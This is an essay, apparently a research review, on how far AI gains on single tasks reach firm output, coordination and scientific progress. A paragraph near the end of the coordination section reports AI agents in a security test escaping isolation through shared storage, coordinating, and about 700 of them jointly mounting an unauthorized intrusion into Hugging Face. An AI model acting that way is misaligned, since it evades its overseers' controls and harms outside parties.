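These are a model's guesses, and Anthropic has checked them against only one kind of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared Claude's estimates with the recorded times for 1,000 software jobs. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, though Claude had only each job's title and description, while the developers knew the code. The estimates are therefore useful for ranking tasks, but Claude tended to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones.

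The method also leaves out any time people spend checking or fixing Claude's work after the conversation ends, which may partly explain why trials find much smaller effects. A ninefold speed-up saves 89% of the time, while the trials Anthropic lists found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one found a loss of time.

People also skew the figures by bringing Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Appel and colleagues estimate that Claude succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. On METR's benchmark, which gives every model the same set of tasks, the same version of Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person only 2 hours. Some of the gap arises because users can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and because the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. But some of it arises because users don't ask for things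 they expect Claude to fail at.

Selection may even explain part of the difference between high-school and college-level tasks. Explaining a complicated problem to a chatbot takes effort, so people may do it only when they expect to save a lot of time, whereas a quick question is worth asking even if it saves a minute.

People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) applied a similar method to seven of its own technical staff and found speed-ups of 1.5 to 13 times. In a sample of eight pieces of code from one employee, nearly half of the estimated time to write them all by hand was for work the employee wouldn't have done without AI. If someone builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the method gives a speed-up of 10, even if the dashboard was worth only an hour's work. METR therefore treats its figures as rough upper limits on how much more productive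 its staff became.

Tasks done without AI also lower the overall speed-up. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a speed-up of 4 and four hours in meetings. The researcher does sixteen hours' worth of coding and four hours of meetings, or twenty hours' worth of work in eight, for an overall speed-up of 2.5.

Anthropic's later reports changed the picture only slightly. The March report (Anthropic, 2026) covers conversations from February, after more capable models were released. The average request had become slightly simpler, falling from 12.2 to 11.9 years of schooling, mainly because more people were asking about things like sports and home repairs. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often than newer users on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use it better, or people who got poor results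 may have stopped using it. The report's main text includes no new speed-up figures, so the figures of 9 and 12 still describe the models of November 2025.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users. Of these, 86% said that AI had made them faster, 82% that it had widened the range of work they could do, and 69% that it had improved the quality of their work. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR suspects that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew how badly the developers in its first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group.

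## When individuals work faster, does the firm finish more?

Workers in METR's survey reported a smaller gain in value than in speed, and their employers may gain even less. An hour saved on one task adds to a firm's output only if someone spends it on work the firm was waiting for.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms for six months. The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents. The software logged when people read emails, joined meetings and edited documents, but it didn't record what they wrote.

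In the second half of the trial, workers who used Copilot spent about two fewer hours a week on email. An earlier version of the paper averaged over the whole trial and put the saving at 1.3 hours for everyone offered the tool. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours the average participant had been spending on email. These regular users answered about as many conversations as before and gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email.

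Dillon and colleagues did not detect any change in the number or mix of tasks people did. In the earlier version, workers with Copilot completed no more documents than workers without it and spent just as long in meetings, even though they used Copilot most often in Teams, the program for video meetings.

The paper explains this by separating habits that one person can change from habits that need other people. A worker can start reading summaries of long email threads alone, but shortening a meeting requires the agreement of the people who attend it. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which a person can decide to do alone.

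If meeting habits are slow to change because colleagues have to agree on the change, they should change more in teams where many people have Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no significant difference, but their trial had little chance of detecting one. For the typical worker, only 12% of close colleagues had Copilot, and among workers above that level the average was still only 37%.

The trial recorded hours and counts, so it can't show what the saved time was worth. If someone spent two extra hours thinking harder about a budget, the logs would not have captured it.

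### From code to finished software

Software firms keep much better records of what they finish. An engineer saves code changes in small batches called commits, then groups several commits into a pull request for a colleague to review before the code becomes part of the product. Many firms also list jobs as "issues" in a program such as Jira, and close each issue once the new code is in live use.

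Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed this whole chain at 718 firms, using 300 million events recorded from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared what happened after firms adopted two kinds of AI tool: assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, and agents, which carry out longer tasks with less supervision.

Firms chose when to adopt agents, so the study needed an estimate of what would have happened without them. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and a similar firm waits until September. Between February and June, pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 14 at the first firm and from 10 to 11 at the second. The second firm's increase of 1 reflects whatever else was changing in the industry, so the estimated effect of agents is the other 3 pull requests per engineer at the first firm. Economists call this a difference-in-differences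 design, and it is "staggered" when firms adopt at different times.

The estimate is right only if the two firms would have followed the same trend without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and small pilots delay software purchases much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons mostly unrelated to how fast they are growing. A firm that hurried to buy agents because it had a big launch coming would still distort the result.

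Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Assistants had smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. Neither tool significantly raised the number of issues that firms finished, and the estimates for agents rule out a gain of more than 12%.

Economists call the fraction of a gain on one task that shows up in finished output its pass-through. Here it was at most about 40% for the gain in lines of code and 60% for the gain in commits. Issues might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

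Firms could also have used the gain to finish the same work with fewer engineers. The study found no significant change in employment, and for the whole workforce it rules out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so firms could have used some of the gain to employ fewer of them.

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. In their model, AI affects the amount and quality of the code engineers produce, and both determine how much work reviewers have.

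Suppose a team's reviewers have 100 hours a week and each pull request takes an hour to review, so the team finishes 100 a week. With agents, the team writes 123 a week. If each now takes 1.1 hours to review, reviewing them all would take 135 hours. The reviewers can finish only about 91, fewer than before the team had agents.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that the software vendor Faros AI found a similar pattern in 2025 among more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and organization-wide measures of delivery did not improve. The average pull request also grew by 154%, which could explain much of the extra review time. These teams may have differed from others in ways other than their AI use, so the figures are weaker evidence than Chen and Stratton's.

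### How much of a gain reaches the next stage

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the same fading stage by stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately.

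The study covers three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request. The table gives the effect of each tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The column for autonomous agents counts only work the agents did themselves.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
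|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

A release is a finished version that people can download. Adding across the rows gives the paper's headline result that all three generations together raise commits by 180% and releases by 30%. No single developer saw those total gains, because the first column covers people who took up autocomplete in 2022 and the others cover people who took up agents in 2025.

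The percentages also count a developer who made one commit a week the same as one who made fifty, and less active developers gained most. Among the most active quarter, interactive agents raised commits by 62%. That helps explain why these effects are so much larger than Chen and Stratton's, which are averages for whole firms and include engineers who hardly used the tools.

Developers may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make its effect look larger than it is. To check for this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang ran the same analysis on two products without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from a paid GitHub subscription, but a 23% increase after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%.

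Their model of this fading uses the CES formula from the first section, applied to one stage at a time. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with people's effort at the stage itself. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor A while the effort stays the same, this stage's output rises by the factor

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

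Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and people's effort. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete column, so ρ = −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Setting A to 3.28 gives a predicted gain of 54% in files, compared with an observed gain of 51%. Using each predicted gain as A for the next stage gives 30% for commits (observed 36%), 19% for pull requests (observed 11%), 13% for projects (observed 14%) and 9% for releases (observed 10%).

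The formula also implies that unlimited free code would raise files by 59% and releases by about 9.5%, hardly more than the 9% that autocomplete already delivers. A tool that raised pull requests by 20% and did nothing else would increase releases as much as unlimited free code, because its gain would pass through fewer stages.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang describe their model as highly stylized, and they fit its two parameters to only five observations. They also assume that people don't spend the time they save on coding on reviewing, though presumably people do this to some extent. But their estimate of σ is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, even though it comes from a completely different kind of data.

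Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, so they probably helped at later stages too. The gain came mostly from users of Anthropic's Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29%. The effect was close to zero for the other two interactive tools. Autonomous agents raised pull requests more than commits, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves. The bottleneck seems to be moving later in the process as the tools improve.

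After release, an app still has to find users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or they may be just as good but users have no more time to discover and try them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang can't tell which explanation is right. The difference matters a great deal for the value of better reasoning, because better reasoning could improve the design of apps but couldn't give users more time.

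### The cost of checking

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, expects the review problem to spread far beyond software. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he points out that a spreadsheet can carry a bad number forward but doesn't invent arithmetic, whereas AI can produce plausible errors. Anyone accountable for the result therefore has to check it, which takes the same expertise that the AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls the checking time the "verification tax" and subtracts it from the time saved on the draft.

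His example is an emergency court motion from Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which contained citations that AI had made up. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

Frey argues that the time people lose to checking AI output depends on how easily they can see mistakes. Customer support questions are fairly standard, so an agent can tell quickly whether a suggested answer is right. Experienced programmers working on their own projects have to read the code closely, and Frey cites METR's first trial, in which AI slowed them down. METR's later data points towards a time saving, which weakens that example, but firm-level evidence on code review supports the general argument.

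The workflow model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives a reason to expect the tax to shrink. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps in an unbroken chain, the data scientist checks only the report, so adding another step to the chain doesn't add another check.

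A longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere. Suppose AI gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time, every check takes equally long, and the data scientist reruns whatever fails. Checking each step separately takes an average of 3.3 checks per finished report. The whole chain succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so checking only the report takes an average of about 1.4 checks.

At 50% reliability, the data scientist should check every step, because that takes six checks on average, while checking only the finished chain takes eight. Handing over all three steps at once takes fewer checks only above a threshold (about 58% in this example), so small improvements in a weak model may not change how people work. At 99% reliability, the chain needs barely more than one check per report. In this example the number of checks never falls below one, however good the model gets.

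Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on data linking the tasks in each occupation to records of how people use Claude. The steps people hand to AI tend to be adjacent in a workflow. Workers hand over fewer steps in occupations where the AI-suitable ones are scattered, even when the share of suitable steps is the same. Preparing a lecture suits a chain of AI steps because research, slides and examples come one after another, while a tutor keeps switching between explaining and finding out what the student has misunderstood.

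These tests suggest that people hand over work in chains, but they don't measure how long checking takes. Demirer and colleagues assume that a report takes the same effort to verify whether AI did two of the steps behind it or three. Frey would dispute this. A reader can see that a report is clear and well argued without noticing that the AI fetched the wrong year's sales figures, so a proper check may have to go back through the earlier steps. The assumption works better when one quick test covers all the steps, such as checking whether a program produces the right payroll.

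### What kind of limit is review?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that let machines take over much of its checking. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. According to records from 802 developers, the company reached that goal in April 2026, the tenth month.

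Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not undo or fix merged changes any more often than before.

Volume seems to have been the limit here, because automated reviewers handled the extra load with no visible loss of quality. But a company reverses only the changes that someone notices are bad, and some damage, such as code that nobody quite understands, takes years to show. The company had also named merged pull requests as its measure of success, which gave everyone a reason to merge them. He and colleagues did not measure whether customers benefited twice as much.

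Some of the delay in review comes from coordination. A change may have to wait for the one colleague who knows the old billing system or has the authority to approve changes to it, and adding reviewers wouldn't shorten that wait. The gains at this company were mostly in newer code, with very little in code from before 2022. He and colleagues don't establish why, but knowledge that only a few people hold may be one reason. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Mert Demirer expects AI to resolve steps that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

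The quality of thinking also matters, mostly before review begins. Chen and Stratton found that more changes went back for revision after firms adopted agents, so the extra code was probably worse or harder to follow. A model that reasons better would give reviewers cleaner code. If each of the 123 pull requests in the earlier example took 0.8 hours to review instead of 1.1, the same reviewers could finish them all in their 100 hours.

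The evidence on whether better models have already eased the problem is mixed. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the effect on commits rose sharply among the earliest users of Claude Code after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found no clear jump in pull requests after three model releases, including that one. The researchers couldn't see which model each developer was using, so they may have missed a jump. But we would also expect this result if review absorbed the improvement, because commits come before review and a pull request needs a reviewer. Neither study has data on commits or pull requests after April 2026, so both miss the effect of models released since then.

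Better models can reduce how many errors reviewers have to find, but people still decide how much checking to require. The company that He and colleagues studied could let machines review most of its code because the decision was its own. Lawyers often don't have that choice. Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who requires them to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language with traditional legal research. They have to do that research however good the model is, unless the judge changes the rule.

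## Can better thinking reduce the cost of coordination?

Some of the delays described in the last section had little to do with how well anyone reasoned. A code change waited for the one colleague who knew the old billing system, and office workers with an AI assistant spent as long in meetings as before. If better reasoning could shorten such delays, it would be worth much more than the trials on single tasks suggest.

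### Why large teams cost more to run

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, and everybody has more people to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so growing from five people to twenty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190.

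Most organizations avoid this by putting somebody in the middle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, note that a headquarters that deals separately with n local managers needs only n links. Twenty managers need 20 links instead of 190, but all the information has to pass through headquarters, which can absorb only a limited amount.

Firms accept these costs because specialists are more productive together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the reverse scores. Their product needs both skills, so the paper measures competence as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 1.8 for either specialist alone. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5.

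Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people specialize. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. AI could loosen this limit by reducing that cost or by making some coordination unnecessary. For example, one worker who scored 5 at both coding and writing would match the mixed team's competence without coordinating with anyone.

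### The firm as a place to ask for help

Luis Garicano's theory of hierarchies, published in 2000, treats a firm as a way to share scarce knowledge. Workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones up to someone who knows more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI to a version of this theory.

In their model each worker takes on one problem at a time. A worker with knowledge z = 0.8 can solve 80% of problems and asks a "solver" about the rest. Each request uses up h of the solver's time, measured against the time a worker spends on a problem. The number of workers that one solver can support is

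$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

If h is 0.5, a solver can support ten workers. If the solver can handle 95% of problems, the team of eleven solves 9.5 problems, whereas the same people working separately would solve 8.95.

Under the formula, the team could grow to twenty if each request took half as long, or if the workers knew enough to solve 90% of problems themselves and so asked half as often. Better thinking can therefore cut coordination costs even if people communicate no better than before.

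Ide and Talamàs then introduce an AI that can work alone, as a worker, or as a solver. Its effects depend on how much it knows.

A basic AI has about as much knowledge as an ordinary worker. It does routine work cheaply, which lowers workers' wages and makes teams more attractive to set up. Those teams need problem solvers, so the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. The best solvers now supervise AI, which has less knowledge than the people they used to supervise and needs help more often, so their teams shrink. Weaker solvers end up with larger teams, but firms overall become smaller and less productive.

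An advanced AI knows about as much as a solver, an expert who helps workers with problems they can't handle, so it makes expert help cheap. Firms then want more workers to use that help, and the least knowledgeable solvers move into routine work. These former solvers know more than most workers and ask for help less often, so each remaining solver can support a larger team. Firms become larger and more productive. Some may consist of one person supervising AI workers and still produce more than the largest firms did before.

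The most knowledgeable people gain from AI in both cases, while the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is advanced enough. These results assume there is more work than people and computers together can do. If computing power were so plentiful that this was no longer true, everybody who knew less than the AI would become unemployed.

In this model AI changes who knows what, but the time each request takes stays the same. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) instead assumes that AI reduces the share of a manager's capacity needed to coordinate each person. In its newsroom example, each reporter takes up 0.3 of an editor's capacity, so an editor can manage about three reporters. With enough AI, that share falls to 0.05 and the editor can manage twenty. The editor-in-chief can then oversee all the reporters directly, which makes the section editors redundant.

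AI could help all managers or mainly the best ones. If the top editor can manage twenty reporters, Farach's formula implies that an editor half as skilled can manage about eighteen when AI helps everyone almost equally, but only about five when it helps skilled editors much more.

Farach assumes that AI lowers coordination costs and doesn't estimate by how much. He cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public firms, in which firms had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. That fits his model, but it would also fit Garicano's if workers were using AI to answer questions they once took to a manager. Farach also mentions work by Xu and colleagues in which AI has the reverse effect, because workers who rely on it lose skills and need more supervision.

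### Knowledge that stays with the person on the spot

A manager with time for twenty direct reports still needs to know what they know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and the people who have it can't pass it all to a central office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether this will remain true.

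Their example is a chain of cafés. A local manager can spend months learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If the manager owns the café, they keep the benefit of that effort even if they fall out with the chain. If the chain owns it, the manager would lose that benefit on leaving and so has less reason to make the effort. As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, local ownership produces more.

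AI can capture some of the manager's knowledge by learning from sales records, conversations and the habits of skilled staff. Headquarters can then own that knowledge as well as the ovens. AI can also process far more information than a person can, which lets headquarters use the knowledge.

What matters then is how much the cafés gain from joint direction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this gain λ, the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort. They use α for the fraction of that value a manager could realize without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

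$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If managers could realize 20% of the value alone, joint direction would have to raise that value by more than 60%, but any gain would be enough if they could realize none of it alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Much of this effect requires only recording and copying, which AI can do without reasoning better than people. The original incentive problem may also return, because managers who no longer profit from knowing their neighbourhood may stop learning about it, and the chain's records of what customers want would then become outdated.

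### Replacing a colleague with AI

Two experiments tested AI as a substitute for a teammate. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who also ran the consulting experiment described earlier, reported the first in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). They randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI.

People working alone with AI matched the quality of two-person teams without it. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but with it both groups produced a more balanced mix. One person with AI could do work that used to take two, like the worker who scores 5 at both coding and writing.

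Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared the two kinds of partner more directly by randomly pairing 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had, though nearly everyone with an AI partner guessed correctly.

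People with an AI partner made 50% more ads each than people with a human partner, but a human pair still made about a third more ads in total than one person with AI. Raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they drew almost five million views, and found no significant difference in clicks, cost per click or reading time.

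People with an AI partner also sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs, and a larger share of those messages concerned the task. They left 58% of the text work to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs. Human pairs that exchanged more social messages made more ads, while people who exchanged more social messages with an AI partner made fewer, so small talk between people may not be purely overhead.

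Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they can't separate the AI's contribution from the effort of dealing with a human partner. Brooks's problem is also smallest in a team of two, which has only one pair. The experiments suggest that AI can remove the need for some small teams, but they provide little evidence about running a group of two hundred.

### Competence and coordination

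Imas and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Google DeepMind, look at what happens as organizations grow. They separate competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, meaning how well workers function together. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

L is competence and c is the firm's average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The size of that gain depends on φ, which is set at 1.75. When c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, so coordination losses eventually outweigh the gains. Output per worker peaks at a firm size of φ/(1−c) − 1.

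| Coordination score | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.01 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

Doubling competence doubles every number in the last column but doesn't change the best size. So AI can get much better at tasks while firms stay small. In the model, people who are the weakest at both coding and writing can be valuable if they coordinate well. Adding two such coordinators to twelve specialists raises total output from 165 to 182.

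Once the score passes 1, the largest firm is always the most productive. A small improvement in coordination is therefore enough to switch a market from growing by adding small firms to favouring a single giant one. At a score of 1.01, growing from 175 workers to a million raises output per worker by only about 10%, but in a competitive market even a small cost advantage can drive out every rival.

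Jobs can disappear suddenly before AI's coordination score reaches 1. In one example, Imas and colleagues hold AI's competence fixed and raise its coordination score from 0.80. Near 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. In another example, where people and AI work in the same firms, AI gradually replaces people as its competence rises.

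They stress that these are results of a model, not forecasts. The human scores are illustrative. Regulation, limited computing capacity or competition between AI providers could prevent a single giant firm from forming, and a small market can't support one.

AI teams now appear to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord that the output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, where 1 is the threshold. At those values, doubling a team increases output by only 39 to 60%. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use many agents.

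There are reasons to expect AI to make coordination easier. People have limited attention, and much of what they know is hard to put into words, so they lose information when they hand work over. Copies of one AI model can pass on their complete working notes. Imas and colleagues also suggest that copies can pursue a common objective, whereas employees have their own careers to consider.

A common objective isn't guaranteed, though. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test reportedly found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. About 700 of them then worked together on an unauthorized intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, a task nobody had given them.

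### Disagreement, authority and responsibility

Better reasoning is most likely to help with the information-processing parts of coordination, such as finding out who knows something, summarizing a long discussion or explaining an engineer's objection to a salesperson. Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. For the six apartment owners who need a new roof, AI could compare the quotes, answer each owner's questions and draft the agreement. The owner on the ground floor may still refuse to pay a full share for a roof that mostly protects the top floor. A good AI adviser might find a split that everyone accepts, but it can't make the owners want the same thing, and each owner could use AI to argue for a smaller share.

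Even a large improvement in information processing may therefore remove only part of a delay. Suppose the managers in the ten-day project spend two of their five days gathering facts and the other three arguing about whose budget to use. If AI gathered the facts instantly, the three days of argument would remain unless the company changed who had the authority to decide.

A firm has less freedom to change who is legally responsible. An engineer who signs the design for a bridge may have to answer for it in court if the bridge fails, so the engineer has good reason to check the calculations even if the AI that made them is usually right.

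## Which kinds of research move faster when the reasoning improves?

Scientists need fewer sign-offs than bridge engineers do, and their main product is new knowledge, so better reasoning could help research more than almost any other kind of work. But a chemist still has to run the reaction, and a cancer researcher has to wait to see whether patients live longer. Benjamin Jones designed his model of research, mentioned in the first section, to work out how much such tasks hold a field back when AI gets much better at the others.

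### Breadth, depth and the tasks that remain

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data, analyzing it and writing up the result. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do some of them. Machines include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. The tasks combine through the CES formula with σ below 1. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between researchers and machines to make the fastest progress, and gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a researcher would.

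A small improvement in one input to research speeds up progress in proportion to that input's share of spending. Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, and everything else makes up about one third. If all the machines get 1% better, progress speeds up by about 0.33%.

Larger improvements bring less than this rule suggests, because the tasks are weak links. Jones considers the extreme case of machines that are infinitely good at what they do. His result then simplifies to

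$$\text{speed-up} = \left(\frac{1}{R}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where R is the fraction of the original budget that went to tasks the machines still can't do. Jones mostly uses σ = 0.5, which makes the power 2. If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, R is two thirds and progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

The 2.25 is 1.5 times 1.5. Removing the tasks that accounted for a third of the delay makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also stops paying for machines, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people for the tasks that remain.

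Much of the non-wage budget goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, R is five sixths, and even infinitely good AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

AI could also take over tasks that researchers do now. If it does a quarter of those tasks, and all machines are infinitely good, R is one half and the speed-up is 4. If it does 90% of them, R is one fifteenth and the speed-up is 225. The table applies the same formula to machines that improve by a limited amount, assuming they start out doing half of all research tasks.

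| Share of researchers' tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No ceiling |

Machines that are ten times better and take over 90% of researchers' tasks speed up progress more than infinitely good machines that take over half. Jones calls AI transformative in a field if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is roughly the lower end of how much the Industrial Revolution sped up economic growth. AI would have to take over at least about half of researchers' tasks to do that.

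The larger speed-ups in the table depend on hiring. To reach 225, the laboratory hires 50% more researchers and puts its whole staff on the last tenth of the tasks. With the original staff, the speed-up would be 150. One laboratory could hire that many people, but if every laboratory tried, they would compete for the same researchers and wages would rise. If the last tenth consists of waiting for mice to grow old, extra people don't help and the speed-up is 15.

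"Better" in this model means more output per dollar, so an AI that costs a tenth as much counts the same as one that gets ten times as much done for the same price. A brilliant hypothesis has a different effect because it makes every later experiment more useful, as the better design did in the ten-day project. Jones's formula has a term for the productivity of research as a whole, but he keeps it constant, and he acknowledges that he includes creative search "in only a simple way". The model is therefore more informative about faster and cheaper research than about superhuman ideas.

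The speed-ups are also largest at the start. In many fields the easy discoveries come first, and Jones cites evidence of this for economic growth and the density of computer chips. If AI makes such a field advance four times as fast, it reaches the hard problems years sooner and then slows down.

### How strong are the weak links?

Uncertainty about σ matters little to these ceilings while AI does few research tasks, but a great deal once it does most of them. If machines take over no new tasks, the maximum speed-up is 1.8 at σ = 0.3 (the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy), 2.25 at 0.5 and 3.9 at 0.7. If machines take over 90% of researchers' tasks, the same three values give 48, 225 and over 8,000.

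Jones takes the value of 0.5 from a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*. They used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They scored each researcher based on how often others cited their work, then looked for the kind of average of the members' scores that best predicted citations to the team's work.

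Suppose a researcher with a score of 40 writes a paper with one who has a score of 10. The arithmetic mean of their scores is 25 and the harmonic mean is 16. If such teams typically get about 25 citations, a strong member can make up for a weak one, but if they get about 16, the weaker member holds the team back. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated σ, which measures how easily one member's strength substitutes for another's weakness, separately for hundreds of fields. It was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field, which corresponds to the harmonic mean.

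The study varied people, but the model depends on what happens when machines improve. Co-authors also don't correspond neatly to tasks, since two people may share a task or divide the work in ways that a list of names doesn't show. Researchers also choose their co-authors, and a famous professor may write with a first-year student mainly to train the student, and give that paper less ambitious material. Such papers would attract fewer citations for reasons unrelated to weak links, which would make σ look lower than it is.

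The gap between a strong and a weak researcher is also tiny compared with the gap between a person and a computer at arithmetic, so an estimate based on the first may not hold for a gap as large as the second. Over a decade or two, a field might reorganize its work around a very good machine, which a comparison of existing teams can't capture.

Evidence from actual machines is less precise but supports the same conclusion. Regressions, for example, sped up much more than economics did. Similarly, the economist Bronwyn Hall says in a discussion of Jones's paper that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important tasks, partly because new tools create new tasks for them.

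The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Someone designing a cancer drug also has to learn how chemical changes affect what the protein does, find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Jones concludes that doing this one step vastly better hasn't sped up the whole process much.

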